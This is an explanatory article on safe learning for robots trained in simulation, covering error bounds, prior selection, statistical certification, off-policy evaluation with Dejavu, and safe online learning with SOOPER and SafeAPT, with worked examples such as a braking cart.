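Some error bounds depend on an assumption about smoothness. The best-known example is SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015 that tunes a controller on the real machine and tries only settings that it predicts to be safe. It models the controller's performance with a Gaussian process and uses the band μ ± β·σ. A valid multiplier is

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(2 · ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)),

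where R is the size of the noise, λ the noise variance in the model, K the kernel matrix of the data and δ the allowed probability of failure. B is an upper bound on the *RKHS norm* of the unknown function, which roughly measures how strongly the function varies on the scale set by the kernel. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space.) The same norm appears in many proofs for dynamics models based on Gaussian processes.

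Nobody can read B off the data. A function can agree with every measurement and still swing widely between them, so numerical methods give only lower bounds on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive an upper bound from realistic engineering knowledge in non-trivial cases. They found that published implementations simply set β to 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. In their own test on a function with a known norm, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with each of three choices:

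| Choice of β | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| constant value of 2 | 2,862 |
| formula with a wrong norm | 1,338 |
| formula with the true norm | 0 |

With δ = 0.01, at most about 100 unsafe runs would have been acceptable. Making B very large doesn't solve the problem, because the band becomes so wide that the algorithm can't identify anything else as safe to try and stops exploring.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates B from the data. The method generates many random functions that fit the measurements and takes a value near the top of their norms. The guarantee assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, and the data cannot confirm this new assumption either. The method did work on a real inverted pendulum.

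Fiedler and colleagues prefer to base safety on a limit on the noise and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the function can change. Engineers can at least relate these to physical quantities. But estimating the constant from trials is circular, because each trial must already be safe. The estimate can also be too low. In stops from up to 1 m/s, the cart's stopping distance rises by at most 0.38 m per additional m/s. Extending this rate to 2 m/s gives a maximum stopping distance of 0.60 m, but the cart needs 0.77 m.

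*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests taking the constant from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. Taking it from a simulation makes safety depend on the simulator again. In the cart's simulator, the stopping distance rises by up to 0.50 m per additional m/s, which gives a limit of 0.72 m at 2 m/s, still 5 cm too short.

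### Repairing a prior that fails

The quickest repair is to widen the error bound. This makes the robot more cautious, and a bound that is too wide leaves no permissible policy. The right width is also hard to choose, since the errors seen so far give only a minimum.

Refitting the parameters keeps the bound narrow but can blame the wrong cause, such as weak brakes when the real problem is a delay. The refitted model needs to be tested on new data. Even then, an engineer who keeps refitting until a model passes may accept a bad one by chance. If each bad model has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 23% chance that at least one of five will pass.

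Adding a residual model takes more data and computation, and far from the data, the combined model's predictions return to those of the simulator that failed the test.

Another option is to prepare several priors and let the robot's data choose among them. Pautrat, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2017), in *Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Prior Selection for Data-Efficient Direct Policy Search*, build one Gaussian process on each prior's prediction of the reward. For each prior and each candidate policy, they calculate

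score = likelihood of the data under the prior × expected improvement of the policy.

The robot tries the policy with the highest score. Choosing a prior by likelihood alone would work poorly, because early trials usually go badly and the prior that fits them best is one that predicts no policy will work. In a simulated test, an arm with five joints had to reach a target using ten candidate priors, nine made for other targets and one containing no prior knowledge. The arm came within 15 cm of the target after seven or eight trials, but needed more than 20 when the prior was chosen at random or when no prior was used.

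*Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics* (Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret, 2019) extends the idea to robots that cannot return to a starting position between trials. The method simulates many situations, such as a missing leg or a slippery floor, and stores a library of short movements for each. The robot then repeatedly picks the movement that best fits its goal and its experience so far. A real six-legged robot used this method to get past obstacles and reach its goal despite being damaged.

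Both methods aim to learn quickly, and their preference for promising priors is risky when safety matters. If three simulated carts stop in 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 m, a score that rewards expected improvement favours the 0.4 m cart. A cautious learner would keep every prior that the data have not ruled out and act safely under all of them. Both methods also only compare priors with one another, so the one they select can still be poor. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading prior slows learning and that a stored library may contain no movement that works. The engineer still has to test the selected prior against the data.

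If no prior passes, the only option left is to stop the robot and give up the task. This is safe only if the robot has a safe way to stop. A drone in the air can't stand still as a cart can, and even the cart has to use its brakes, whose model has just failed. During early runs, the engineer therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on the model, such as a tether, a foam barrier or a crane that can catch the robot.

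## How is a simulation-trained policy cleared before it runs on the robot?

Tests of the prior model cover only the kind of motion in the recordings. A new policy usually moves the robot differently, so the engineer also needs evidence about that policy on that robot. The obvious test is to run the policy and count failures.

The argument for bounding model errors from samples also works for failures. A policy with failure rate p completes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so n successful runs give, at 95% confidence,

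p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a policy with a 10% failure rate fails during the test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 41% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% |
| 59 | 5% | 99.8% |
| 299 | 1% | almost 100% |

A single failure in 59 runs raises the bound from 5% to about 8%. The drawback of this method, shown in the last column, is that it detects a bad policy by letting it fail on the robot. If the braking cart's policy brakes 0.50 m from the wall, the first trial ends in a collision.

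### Counting failures in simulation

Failures in a simulator do no damage, so the engineer can afford thousands of trials. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, build such a test into training. They use the word *scenario* for a starting state together with a sequence of disturbances. Their method alternates between training and testing:

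1. Train the policy on a small set of scenarios until it breaks no safety limit in any of them, and note its lowest reward.
2. Draw new scenarios at random and run the policy on each.
3. If the policy breaks a limit or earns clearly less than the noted reward, add that scenario to the training set and train again.
4. If the policy passes, enlarge the region of starting states and repeat. If no policy passes for the larger region, go back to the last one that did.

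The resulting policy is certified, with at least 99% confidence, to fail in at most 1% of scenarios drawn from the final region. By the formula above, with 0.01 in place of 0.05, 459 scenarios in a row without a failure are enough. However, as with repeated refitting of a model, the confidence applies to only one round of testing, so a loop that submits many bad policies may eventually pass one by chance.

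The team tested the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a quadrotor drone. The starting region came from a linear controller proven safe for a simplified model. The final region had 6 times the starting volume for the cart-pole and 224 times for the quadrotor. These figures differ mainly because the cart-pole's state has 4 dimensions and the quadrotor's has 12. In both cases, the region grew by about 57% per dimension on average.

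Four standard learning methods, all trained with domain randomization, failed the same test. In the enlarged regions, their policies broke a limit in 7 to 20% of cart-pole scenarios and 15 to 54% of quadrotor scenarios. Their average rewards had all levelled off at similar values, so the training curves did not show these differences. The comparison favours the new method because only that method could train on the scenarios it had failed.

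### What carries over to hardware

The certificate does not carry over to the real robot, because all its scenarios come from the simulator. A policy that brakes 0.55 m from the wall would pass 459 simulated stops, since the simulated cart needs only 0.50 m. The real cart needs 0.77 m and would hit the wall every time. The simulation lemma could convert a simulated failure rate into a real one, but only with a bound on the sim-to-real gap. Curcio and colleagues leave the link between their certificate and real-world guarantees to future work.

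The hardware trials are encouraging, but policies with the same certificate performed very differently. Two cart-pole policies passed verification, one trained with random noise in its sensor readings and commands and the other trained without it. When the real cart-pole started up to 0.28 m from the target, the policy trained with noise settled within 2 seconds in every reported case, even with a powerful fan blowing at the cart-pole. The policy trained without noise took 14 seconds or more. The quadrotor versions of both policies completed a course in a flight cage with the fan on, while the linear controller failed despite its mathematical proof.

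Policies from the first training stage had also passed verification, but only for the smaller starting region, and they did worse. The cart-pole policy trained without noise failed to stabilise the system. Neither quadrotor policy completed the course in a more detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer, so the team found these failures without damaging a drone. Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region indicates whether a policy is ready for deployment. However, their evidence comes from only two robots, and the course may have taken the drone outside the smaller region, where the certificate did not apply.

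Some properties of a policy carry over from simulation to the robot because they do not involve the dynamics. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, divide a controller into two networks. A large network interprets images and instructions. A small one, with two layers of 32 units, chooses the action based on the large network's output and safety readings such as distances to obstacles. A verification program then identifies, with a small statistical error, the inputs for which the small network never picks a forbidden action, such as driving towards a close obstacle, whatever the large network outputs. At runtime, a shield checks the actions for all other inputs.

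This check covers only the network, so its result holds on the robot as well as in simulation. Corsi and colleagues transferred a navigation policy to a physical wheeled robot without retraining. For the braking cart, however, the check could show only that the network always commands braking within 0.6 m of the wall, not that the brakes can stop the cart in that distance.

### Correcting simulated runs with a few real ones

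If some real trials of the new policy are acceptable, simulation can reduce how many the engineer needs. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy on many simulated tasks and repeat a random few of them on the robot. They then estimate the real average score as

average simulated score on all tasks + average of (real score − simulated score) on the repeated tasks.

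Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated tasks. On the 20 tasks that the engineer repeats on the robot, it succeeds 17 times in simulation and 13 times in reality. The real trials alone suggest a success rate of 65%. But these 20 tasks were harder than usual, since the policy succeeded in 85% of them in simulation, compared with 90% overall. The engineer adds this 5-point difference to the real success rate to get a corrected estimate of 70%, and any constant error in the simulator cancels out in the subtraction.

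How much the simulation helps depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated scores on the same task. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated scores by an adjustable weight. With n paired tasks, k additional simulated tasks and the best weight, the variance of their estimate is

(1/n) · (1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)) · variance of the real scores.

With unlimited simulation, the number of real trials needed to estimate a policy's performance to a given precision falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real scores. The reduction is 25% for a correlation of 0.5 and 81% for 0.9. To raise the correlation, Luo and colleagues also train a function that predicts the real score from the simulated score and features of the task. The pairs of simulated and real scores used to train this function cannot also be used in the estimate.

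Badithela and colleagues keep the weight at 1 and calculate confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials. They tested two policies on a robot arm that had to pick up toy kitchen items and put them on a plate or in a box, with 60 paired evaluations in each experiment.

| Policy | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object, tested on many | 0.72 | over 25% |
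| Trained on seven objects, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Same policy, without the hardest starting position | −0.05 | none |

In the last row, which leaves out the hardest position, the policy succeeded more often, but the simulator could no longer predict which of the remaining trials would go badly. This is a bad sign for safety testing. A policy that is nearly ready for deployment rarely fails, so simulation may reduce testing the least when the engineer needs the most trials. These methods also estimate only an average. Luo and colleagues stress that validation must also cover rare extreme outcomes and known types of failure, which their method does not address.

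The interval in *Sim2Val* depends on a variance estimate, which may be too low when there are few pairs. In a test with one simulator standing in for reality, Badithela and colleagues found that such intervals could miss the true mean more often as the number of simulated runs grew. *X4Val* (2026) extends the approach to unpaired data, such as real runs from earlier versions of the policy.

### Judging a policy from another policy's runs

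In Dejavu, a method by Tangri and Calliess, a *candidate* policy trained in simulation must pass an evaluation before it runs on the robot. The robot must already operate under a safe *baseline policy*, and the evaluation uses only data from the baseline's runs. This works if the baseline chooses its actions partly at random, because it then sometimes does what the candidate would do.

Suppose the cart's baseline brakes early in 90% of runs and late in 10%. Early braking never ends in a collision, but late braking does one time in five because the floor is sometimes wet. In 1,000 runs of the baseline, about 100 brake late and 20 of those collide. The candidate would brake late in half of its runs, five times as often as the baseline, so each of these collisions counts five times. Its estimated collision rate is 20 · 5 / 1,000 = 10%, compared with 2% for the baseline. This exceeds the budget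 of 5%, so the candidate fails the test without having to run on the cart.

This technique is called *importance weighting*. If π(a|s) is the baseline's probability of taking action a in state s, and π̃(a|s) the candidate's, the weight of a run up to step t is

ρ_t = the product of π̃(a|s) / π(a|s) over all steps up to t.

The candidate's expected cost on the real robot is then exactly

J_c(π̃) = average over baseline runs of Σ_t γᵗ · ρ_t · c_t,

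where c_t is the cost at step t and γ the discount factor. Both policies act on the same robot, so the probabilities of the robot's responses cancel when one divides the probability of a run under one policy by its probability under the other. The engineer needs to know how both policies choose actions, but does not need to know the dynamics. No simulator appears in the formula.

The weakness of the method is that the weights multiply. If the candidate is only 10% more likely than the baseline to take each action in a run, the weight after 100 steps is almost 14,000, and that one run can dominate the average. Tangri and Calliess therefore cap ρ_t at a value ρ_max, known as the *clip*. The score of a run of H steps is

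X = Σ_t γᵗ · min(ρ_t, ρ_max) · c_t.

If no cost exceeds c_max, the score lies between 0 and a known maximum, w = ρ_max · c_max · (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ).

### A bound that holds at any time

Checking the results after every few runs would let the engineer stop as soon as the candidate passes, but with an ordinary 95% bound, each additional check gives an unsafe candidate another chance to pass by luck. Dejavu instead uses a *betting confidence sequence*, a method for bounding averages that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed.

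Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the average score, divided by w, is below some value m. After run n, with score X_n, the capital becomes

K_n = K_{n−1} · (1 + λ_n · (m − X_n/w)).

The gambler sets the stake λ_n before seeing the result of the run. The capital grows if the score is below m·w and shrinks if the score is above it. If the true average is m or higher, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the probability that the capital *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. If the capital reaches 20 times its starting value at any point, that is therefore evidence at the 5% level that the true average is below m.

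The upper bound U_n is w times the largest m for which the gambler has not yet reached 1/α. The candidate replaces the baseline if

U_n + γᴴ · c_max/(1 − γ) ≤ d,

where d is the safety budget. The second term allows for costs after step H. It is negligible for runs of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99. For runs of 100 steps, it would be 37, so the test is useful for short tasks only if the cost ends with the episode.

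### What a poor simulator does to the test

The simulator produces the candidate but has no part in judging it. An inaccurate simulator may propose many unsafe candidates, and each still has at most the stated chance of passing. It does increase the number of real runs that the test needs, which depends on the *slack* s, the distance between the average score and the budget (less the allowance for late costs). The expected number of runs before a candidate passes is at least

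2 · ln(1/α) · max((1 + σ²/s²)/κ, Γ/s).

Here σ² is the variance of the score, Γ is roughly w − d, and κ is close to 1 when the budget is small compared with w.

One of Tangri and Calliess's benchmarks has a budget of 5 and a maximum score w of 272, and its first test has a level α of 1.9%. The second term in the formula then gives these minimum numbers of runs:

| Candidate's real expected cost | Slack | Expected runs before it passes, at least |
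|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 425 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 850 |
| 4 | 1 | 2,100 |
| 5 or more | none | cannot pass, except by statistical error |

Suppose the simulator predicts a cost of 2.5 for a candidate. If the real cost is 4, the candidate is still safe, but the test needs at least 2,100 runs instead of 850. The benchmark allows only 1,024 new runs per candidate, so Dejavu would probably not clear this one. A real cost below the simulated one makes the test easier.

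The simulation lemma shows that the slack is at least the real budget minus the simulated budget, minus the possible effect of the sim-to-real gap. An engineer can therefore compensate for a poor simulator by training with a smaller simulated budget. In the benchmarks, the two budgets were equal, so this lower limit was zero or negative and could not guarantee in advance that any candidate would pass.

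### An error budget for unlimited updates

A robot that keeps improving needs many tests, and the chance of at least one error grows with each test. High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), introduced by Thomas and colleagues in 2015, also judges candidates by importance weighting, but its guarantee covers each test separately. If each test has a 7.5% error probability and ten unsafe candidates are tested independently, the chance of approving at least one could reach 54%. HCPI also fixes the amount of data for each test in advance.

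Dejavu instead divides a total error probability α over an endless series of shares:

α/2 + α/6 + α/12 + α/20 + … = α

The shares shrink quickly, and a test with a smaller share needs more data, but both data and error probability can be reused. After a refusal, the next candidate can use the runs already collected, since the baseline has not changed. After a promotion, the next test can reuse the error probability of the test that just passed. This is valid because if the promoted candidate was safe, its test did not cause an unsafe deployment and its share is still available. If it was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and further errors cannot make it fail again. After many promotions in a row, the error probability available to each test settles at about 65% of α instead of falling to zero.

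The resulting theorem shows that the probability that Dejavu *ever* deploys an unsafe policy is at most α plus the probability that the initial policy was unsafe. In the experiments, these were 7.5% and 2.5%, for a bound of 10%. "Unsafe" again refers to expected cost, so a policy that counts as safe can still cause accidents.

### Three simulated benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu with pairs of simulators. Candidates trained in one, and the other took the place of the real robot.

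| | Running robot | Navigation | Icy grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1 for each step | above 3.21 m/s | in a hazard zone | on an icy tile |
| Budget | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| How the stand-in for reality differs | motors 10–30% stronger, up to 20% less damping | motors 10–30% stronger, 10–35% less damping, delay of one step | moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% |
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
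| Steps of "real" data Dejavu used, on average | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |

They repeated every experiment with 20 random seeds and compared four methods:

- *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO) learns directly on the target system and limits only the size of the violation in each update. It reached the highest reward but frequently deployed policies that exceeded the budget.
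- HCPI stayed within the budget but hardly improved on the initial policy.
- SPiDR, which penalises actions whose outcome differs between simulators, also stayed within the budget.
- Dejavu met its safety guarantee on all three benchmarks and earned more reward than HCPI and SPiDR.

The comparison with SPiDR is hard to interpret because Tangri and Calliess tuned SPiDR's penalty weight on the target system but counted it as using no target data. For each benchmark, they tried four or five weights with three seeds each. Dejavu needed no such tuning, but it needed millions of steps. HCPI was handicapped in a different way, because it trained its candidates on 64 episodes of target data per round, while Dejavu trained its candidates on 4.1 million simulated steps.

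Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm the 10% limit. Even if all 20 had stayed safe throughout, the zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of 14%.

No physical robot was used. At 100 steps per second, collecting the data for the running robot would take about 27 hours of motion, plus time to reset it between episodes. A machine that works every day could supply this much data, but a research robot that an operator has to carry back to its starting point probably could not.

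### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem assumes that the weights never reach the clipping limit. If they do, clipping lowers some scores and makes the candidate look safer than it is. The *retained mass*, the average weight after clipping, would be exactly 1 if no weights were clipped. In the experiments it was 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98, so some weights were clipped on all three benchmarks, and the theorem does not strictly apply to any of them.

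Tangri and Calliess also prove a limit on the resulting error. The test underestimates the cost by at most

c_max · Σ_t γᵗ · (1 − retained mass at step t).

They report the retained mass only as a mean. If that mean applied at every step, the limits would be as follows:

| Benchmark | Retained mass | Largest possible underestimate | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 0.80 | 20 | 5 |
| Navigation | 0.92 | 8 | 8 |
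| Icy grid | 0.98 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

These limits are near or above the budgets, so they would not rule out an unsafe promotion. The actual errors were probably much smaller, because the limit assumes the maximum cost in every clipped step, and the weights tend to reach the clip late in an episode, when costs count for less. Separate evaluations of every deployed policy also supported the safety claim. An engineer could restore the guarantee by estimating the retained mass from the data and adding the possible underestimate to the bound, but many candidates would then fail.

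The clip has less effect when the candidate stays close to the baseline, and Dejavu's training penalises departures from it. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and even a small divergence per step adds up over a long run. With a divergence of 0.001 per step and the experiments' clip of 2.7, the retained mass would be about 0.997 after 100 steps but only 0.71 after 1,000. This may be why the icy grid, with its short episodes, had the highest value. Long tasks therefore require many small updates, each tested separately.

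A candidate also cannot use an action that the baseline never takes, because the recordings contain no information about it. If the baseline always brakes 1.0 m from the wall, the engineer has to make it vary its braking point on the real cart, and the varied policy must also be safe.

The candidate policy must not depend on the runs used to test it. If the engineer refits the simulator to the current baseline's runs and trains the next candidate in it, those runs cannot also be used to test that candidate. The engineer can instead fit the simulator to data from earlier baselines, or reserve some of the current runs for fitting and test on the rest.

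Dejavu also assumes that episodes are independent and that the dynamics never change. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many working systems run without resets and change over time. If the cart's brakes wear down after the baseline's runs, the certificate no longer applies.

On a new robot, the hardest assumption to meet is that the initial policy is safe. No earlier policy can supply data for it, so it has to pass the test on data from its own runs. On the running benchmark, even a first policy with no cost would need about 140 episodes to pass. For this benchmark and the navigation task, Tangri and Calliess trained the first policy in simulation with a much smaller cost budget. They chose that budget by testing policies under the most adverse dynamics in the "real" range, which they had defined themselves. An engineer with a physical robot does not know this range. The first policy would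 have to come from a cautious hand-written controller or from pessimistic training such as SPiDR's, and the robot would still need a tether or a crane for the first few hundred episodes.

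## How does the robot learn online without breaking its safety limits?

A policy that is safe on every plausible model is usually too cautious for the real robot. At 2 m/s, the braking cart starts braking 1.0 m from the wall but needs only 0.77 m. To use the remaining 23 cm, it has to learn about its brakes from runs on the hardware, and each run has to respect the safety limit.

Most methods repeat the same loop. The robot does only what the worst plausible model allows and records what happens. It then discards the models that the recording contradicts and works out what the worst of the remaining ones allows. For the cart at 2 m/s, the loop might go as follows:

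| Knowledge | Braking rate | Delay | Braking must start at | Real cart stops short of the wall by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | 2.5–5 m/s² | 0–0.1 s | 1.00 m | 23 cm |
| After several cautious stops | 2.9–3.1 m/s² | 0.04–0.06 s | 0.81 m | 4 cm |
| Perfect | 3 m/s² | 0.05 s | 0.77 m | 0 cm |

The worst-case stopping distance in the middle row is 2 · 0.06 + 2²/(2 · 2.9) = 0.81 m. The cart learned that it could start braking 0.81 m from the wall without having to try it. During a stop that begins at 1.0 m, the speed sensor measures the delay before the cart slows down and its deceleration, and both are the same if braking begins at 0.81 m.

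With the new knowledge, the robot can also move faster. At a distance of 1.0 m, the highest safe speed rises from 2.0 to 2.24 m/s, which adds states to the safe set. This *expansion of the safe set* relies on the assumption that the brakes work the same way at both speeds. With a model based only on the assumption of smooth dynamics, the robot would have to expand the set in smaller steps and collect data at each one.

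### When SOOPER calls the fallback

Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER algorithm applies this loop to robots whose safe set nobody can write down. It needs a fallback policy that is safe on every model in the initial set F₀, such as one trained in simulation with SPiDR's penalty. A second policy learns the task, but at each step it may act only if the fallback could still keep the run within its safety budget afterwards.

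SOOPER therefore estimates the cost of taking the proposed action a in state s and leaving everything after that to the fallback:

Q(s, a) = expected total of γᵗ · (c + λ·σ_n)

Here c is the cost of a step, σ_n is the size of the model's epistemic uncertainty, and μ_n is the best-guess model used in the calculation. As in SPiDR, a penalty replaces the search for the worst plausible model. If λ is large enough, the estimated cost is provably never lower than the cost under that worst model.

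The learning policy's action goes ahead at step t if

cost so far + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d,

where d is the budget. Otherwise, the fallback acts. Suppose a robot may spend 8 steps in hazard zones and has already spent 5. Ignoring the discount, an action with Q = 2 would go ahead and one with Q = 4 would not.

Suppose the cart's fallback is "brake fully whenever the wall is within 1.0 m". Before the first run, the rule switches to the fallback at about 1.0 m, because rolling for one more step could end in a collision under the worst model. After the cautious stops, the learning policy can keep rolling until 0.81 m. The fallback is the same, but the cart has learned that it can switch later and still stop in time.

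The value of λ in the proof is

λ = C · γ/(1−γ) · (1 + √D) · β/σ,

where D is the number of state dimensions, β the safety multiplier of the error band, σ the standard deviation of the noise and C the larger of the maximum cost per step and a constant of the kernel. With γ = 0.99, D = 3, β = 2, σ = 0.01 and C = 1, λ is about 54,000. A model error band with σ_n = 0.0001, a hundredth of the noise, would then add 5.4 to the cost of every step, although no real step can cost more than 1. A robot with this λ would hardly ever leave its fallback. In practice, λ is a setting to tune. When Wendl and colleagues varied it on a simulated pole, larger values made constraint satisfaction more robust, and smaller ones earned more reward.

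### Optimistic planning inside the learned model

Between real runs, the learning policy trains on runs simulated with the learned model, where it can crash without damaging the robot. A simulated run ends when the switching rule would call the fallback. The policy then receives a single final reward, which is a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would collect from that state onwards.

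Suppose a car can pass obstacles on a tight line that earns 14 points, a wider line that earns 11, or the fallback's detour, which earns 9. On the tight line, the rule would intervene after the car has earned 3 points, and the fallback would earn 5 more. The tight line therefore earns only 8 points in training, and the car learns to take the wider one. Once better data keep the rule from intervening, the tight line earns its full 14 points.

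This removes the safety budget from the training problem, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. Ending episodes early already teaches the policy to avoid situations that would trigger the fallback. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the policy on the pole and the race car had no way to learn that it was triggering the fallback, and safety costs stayed high.

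The simulated reward also includes a bonus for uncertainty:

(λ_explore + λ_expand) · σ_n

The exploration part of the bonus resembles the bonuses of ordinary reinforcement learning, which encourage a robot to try promising actions with uncertain outcomes. Safe learning also needs the expansion part, because the best policy may lie outside the set that the robot is currently allowed to try. For example, a delivery robot could save time on a steep ramp, but the safety rule forbids it because the model's estimate of the grip is too uncertain. Driving on the gentle lower end of the ramp earns no task reward, but it shows how well the wheels grip, so the expansion part encourages the robot to go there.

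Earlier methods usually expanded the safe set in a separate phase without any task reward. Wendl and colleagues object that the robot can perform arbitrarily badly during this phase because it ignores its task. Combining both bonuses with the task reward avoids this, but their weights still affect performance. On the simulated pole, the total reward lost during learning was lowest with an intermediate bonus. With a smaller bonus, the safe set did not grow enough, and with a larger one, the robot spent too much time exploring.

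### What the two theorems promise

The first theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy SOOPER runs on the robot stays within the expected-cost budget in every episode. The second limits the regret, here the total reward lost over N episodes compared with the best safe policy:

regret ≤ O(Γ^(7/2) · √N)

Γ is the *maximal information gain*, the most the robot could still learn about the dynamics from N·log N measurements. The average loss per episode shrinks to zero if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). This holds for very smooth dynamics, such as those described by the squared exponential kernel, for which Γ grows only logarithmically. For rougher dynamics, the bound may be too loose to be useful.

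The proof splits the loss into two parts. One comes from planning with an imperfect model, and the other from interruptions, because the rule would sometimes trigger the fallback even if the robot were following the best policy. Both parts shrink as the model's uncertainty decreases.

The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- The noise is Gaussian, with the same variance everywhere.
- The engineer knows Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost, and an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics. No data can confirm that last bound.
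- The model is calibrated at every state and action, in all episodes at once.
- The fallback meets the budget on every model in F₀. On the real robot, its expected future cost from any state is also no higher than that of the best safe policy.
- The best safe policy stays strictly below the budget.

The fallback must work wherever the learning policy calls it, including in states it did not visit during its own training in simulation. For example, a fallback that always drives slowly may never have learned to recover from a skid, which is when a faster-driving policy would have to hand over control.

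Rare, random accidents can also exceed the budget, because it limits an average over many runs, while the switching rule counts the cost of the current run. Suppose the budget is 0.05 collisions per run and a run has ten risky moments. At each one, the learning policy takes a 4% chance of a collision, after which the fallback could avoid all further risk. The first risk passes the check because 0.04 is below 0.05. If no collision occurs, the cost so far is still zero, so the next risk passes too. Over the whole run, the chance of a collision reaches 34%, nearly seven times the budget, even with a perfect model.

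The stated assumptions do not appear to exclude this case. With a known model, one could fix the rule by counting each risk against the budget when the robot takes it, whether or not an accident follows. The second risk would then bring the total to 0.08, and the fallback would act instead. The problem matters less when costs build up gradually, as when a joint moves too fast for many steps, because the accumulated cost stays close to its expected value.

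### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The practical version takes σ_n from the spread of predictions across a neural-network ensemble. Nobody has proven that this spread is calibrated, so the guarantee does not cover the experiments.

In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies on altered dynamics, then continued learning on the original dynamics. The tasks included a walking humanoid, navigation among hazards and a race car whose training simulator left out tyre forces. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five, and on each it did at least as well as every other method that met the budget. Two of the three competitors were standard algorithms for constrained problems, which engineers might well use for fine-tuning but which don't guarantee safety during learning. The third, SAILR, also relies on a backup policy. Each cost was an average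 over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget.

Further simulated tests varied the starting point:

- *Logged data.* The team trained a fallback on 2 million recorded transitions from a navigation task, with a version of MOPO that also handles a safety budget. SOOPER then improved on it within the budget and did better than the other methods.
- *Camera images.* A pole-balancing policy that saw only small greyscale images also stayed within the budget and came close to the best possible reward.
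- *A hand-written fallback.* In a navigation task with a smaller goal than in pretraining, simply braking when in danger was safe but slowed learning. Policies that had to learn the task from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes. The simulation-trained policy was therefore useful as a starting point as well as a safeguard.
- *Disturbed commands.* Random errors of up to 0.25 in commands between −1 and 1 did not break the budget, although the theorem does not cover such noise.

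The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the motors and motion-capture system made this harder. As in SPiDR's race car trials, the safety cost covered collisions and leaving the arena. Starting from a policy trained in a physics-based simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward while the measured cost stayed within the constraint throughout learning. The reported results are averages over five random seeds.

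In a second version, the fallback came from 25,000 real transitions, about ten minutes of driving, and the result was similar. These data still depended on the simulator, because the policy that collected them had been trained in it.

These are some of the best hardware results for safe online learning that starts from a simulator. But they come from one small car on one course, and an average over five seeds can hide a single bad run. The car can also touch a tyre without breaking, so the test is more forgiving than one where contact causes damage. The trials show that the switching rule works on a fast machine with real delays, but they cannot confirm that the probability of an accident is small.

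### Choosing among policies prepared in simulation

A robot can also do most of its learning beforehand and use real trials only to choose among the policies it has learned. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) first builds a library of policies in simulation. For a robot that hits a hockey puck, the method divides the table into cells and, for each cell, looks for a policy that sends the puck there. It runs every candidate under several simulated conditions, such as different amounts of friction, and records the worst safety score. If two policies reach the same cell, the safer one stays in the library.

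On the real robot, two Gaussian processes predict each policy's reward and safety score, with the simulated values as their prior mean. The robot then tries the policy with the highest expected improvement in reward among those that satisfy

predicted safety − κ · uncertainty ≥ required safety.

If the Gaussian process is accurate, the chance that a trial breaks the safety limit is at most 2.3% for κ = 2 and 0.13% for κ = 3. At 2.3% per trial, fifteen independent trials would have a 29% chance of at least one violation. These bounds hold only if the predicted mean and spread, which start from the simulator, are accurate.

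For example, a simulated asteroid lander had to hover at 100 m without ever dropping below 40 m, and the strength of gravity was unknown. In its first trial, the lander hovered at around 200 m because the safety of lower flights was too uncertain. It came down step by step in later trials.

The next table gives the average number of safety violations per experiment, with 20 trials in simulation and 15 on hardware.

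| Method | Lander | Simulated arm | Simulated hockey | Real hockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Safety scores taken from simulation, never updated | 2.20 | 0.93 | 15.73 | 4.4 |
| Library built with one simulated condition | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 3.0 |
| No library | 1.13 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.72 |

In the hardware trials, a Kuka robot arm used a floorball stick to hit a puck towards a target 10 cm from the edge of the safe area. Across eight experiments, it committed no violations and reached 97% of the maximum reward on average. The second row shows most clearly why updates from real trials matter. Its library was as cautious as SafeAPT's, since each policy had been scored under its worst simulated condition, but without those updates it repeatedly sent the puck out of bounds.

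SafeAPT is quick because it chooses from a ready-made library of policies. Fifteen 9-second trials take just over two minutes. But it can't find a policy outside that library, and Kaushik and colleagues suggest SafeOpt for any further refinement.

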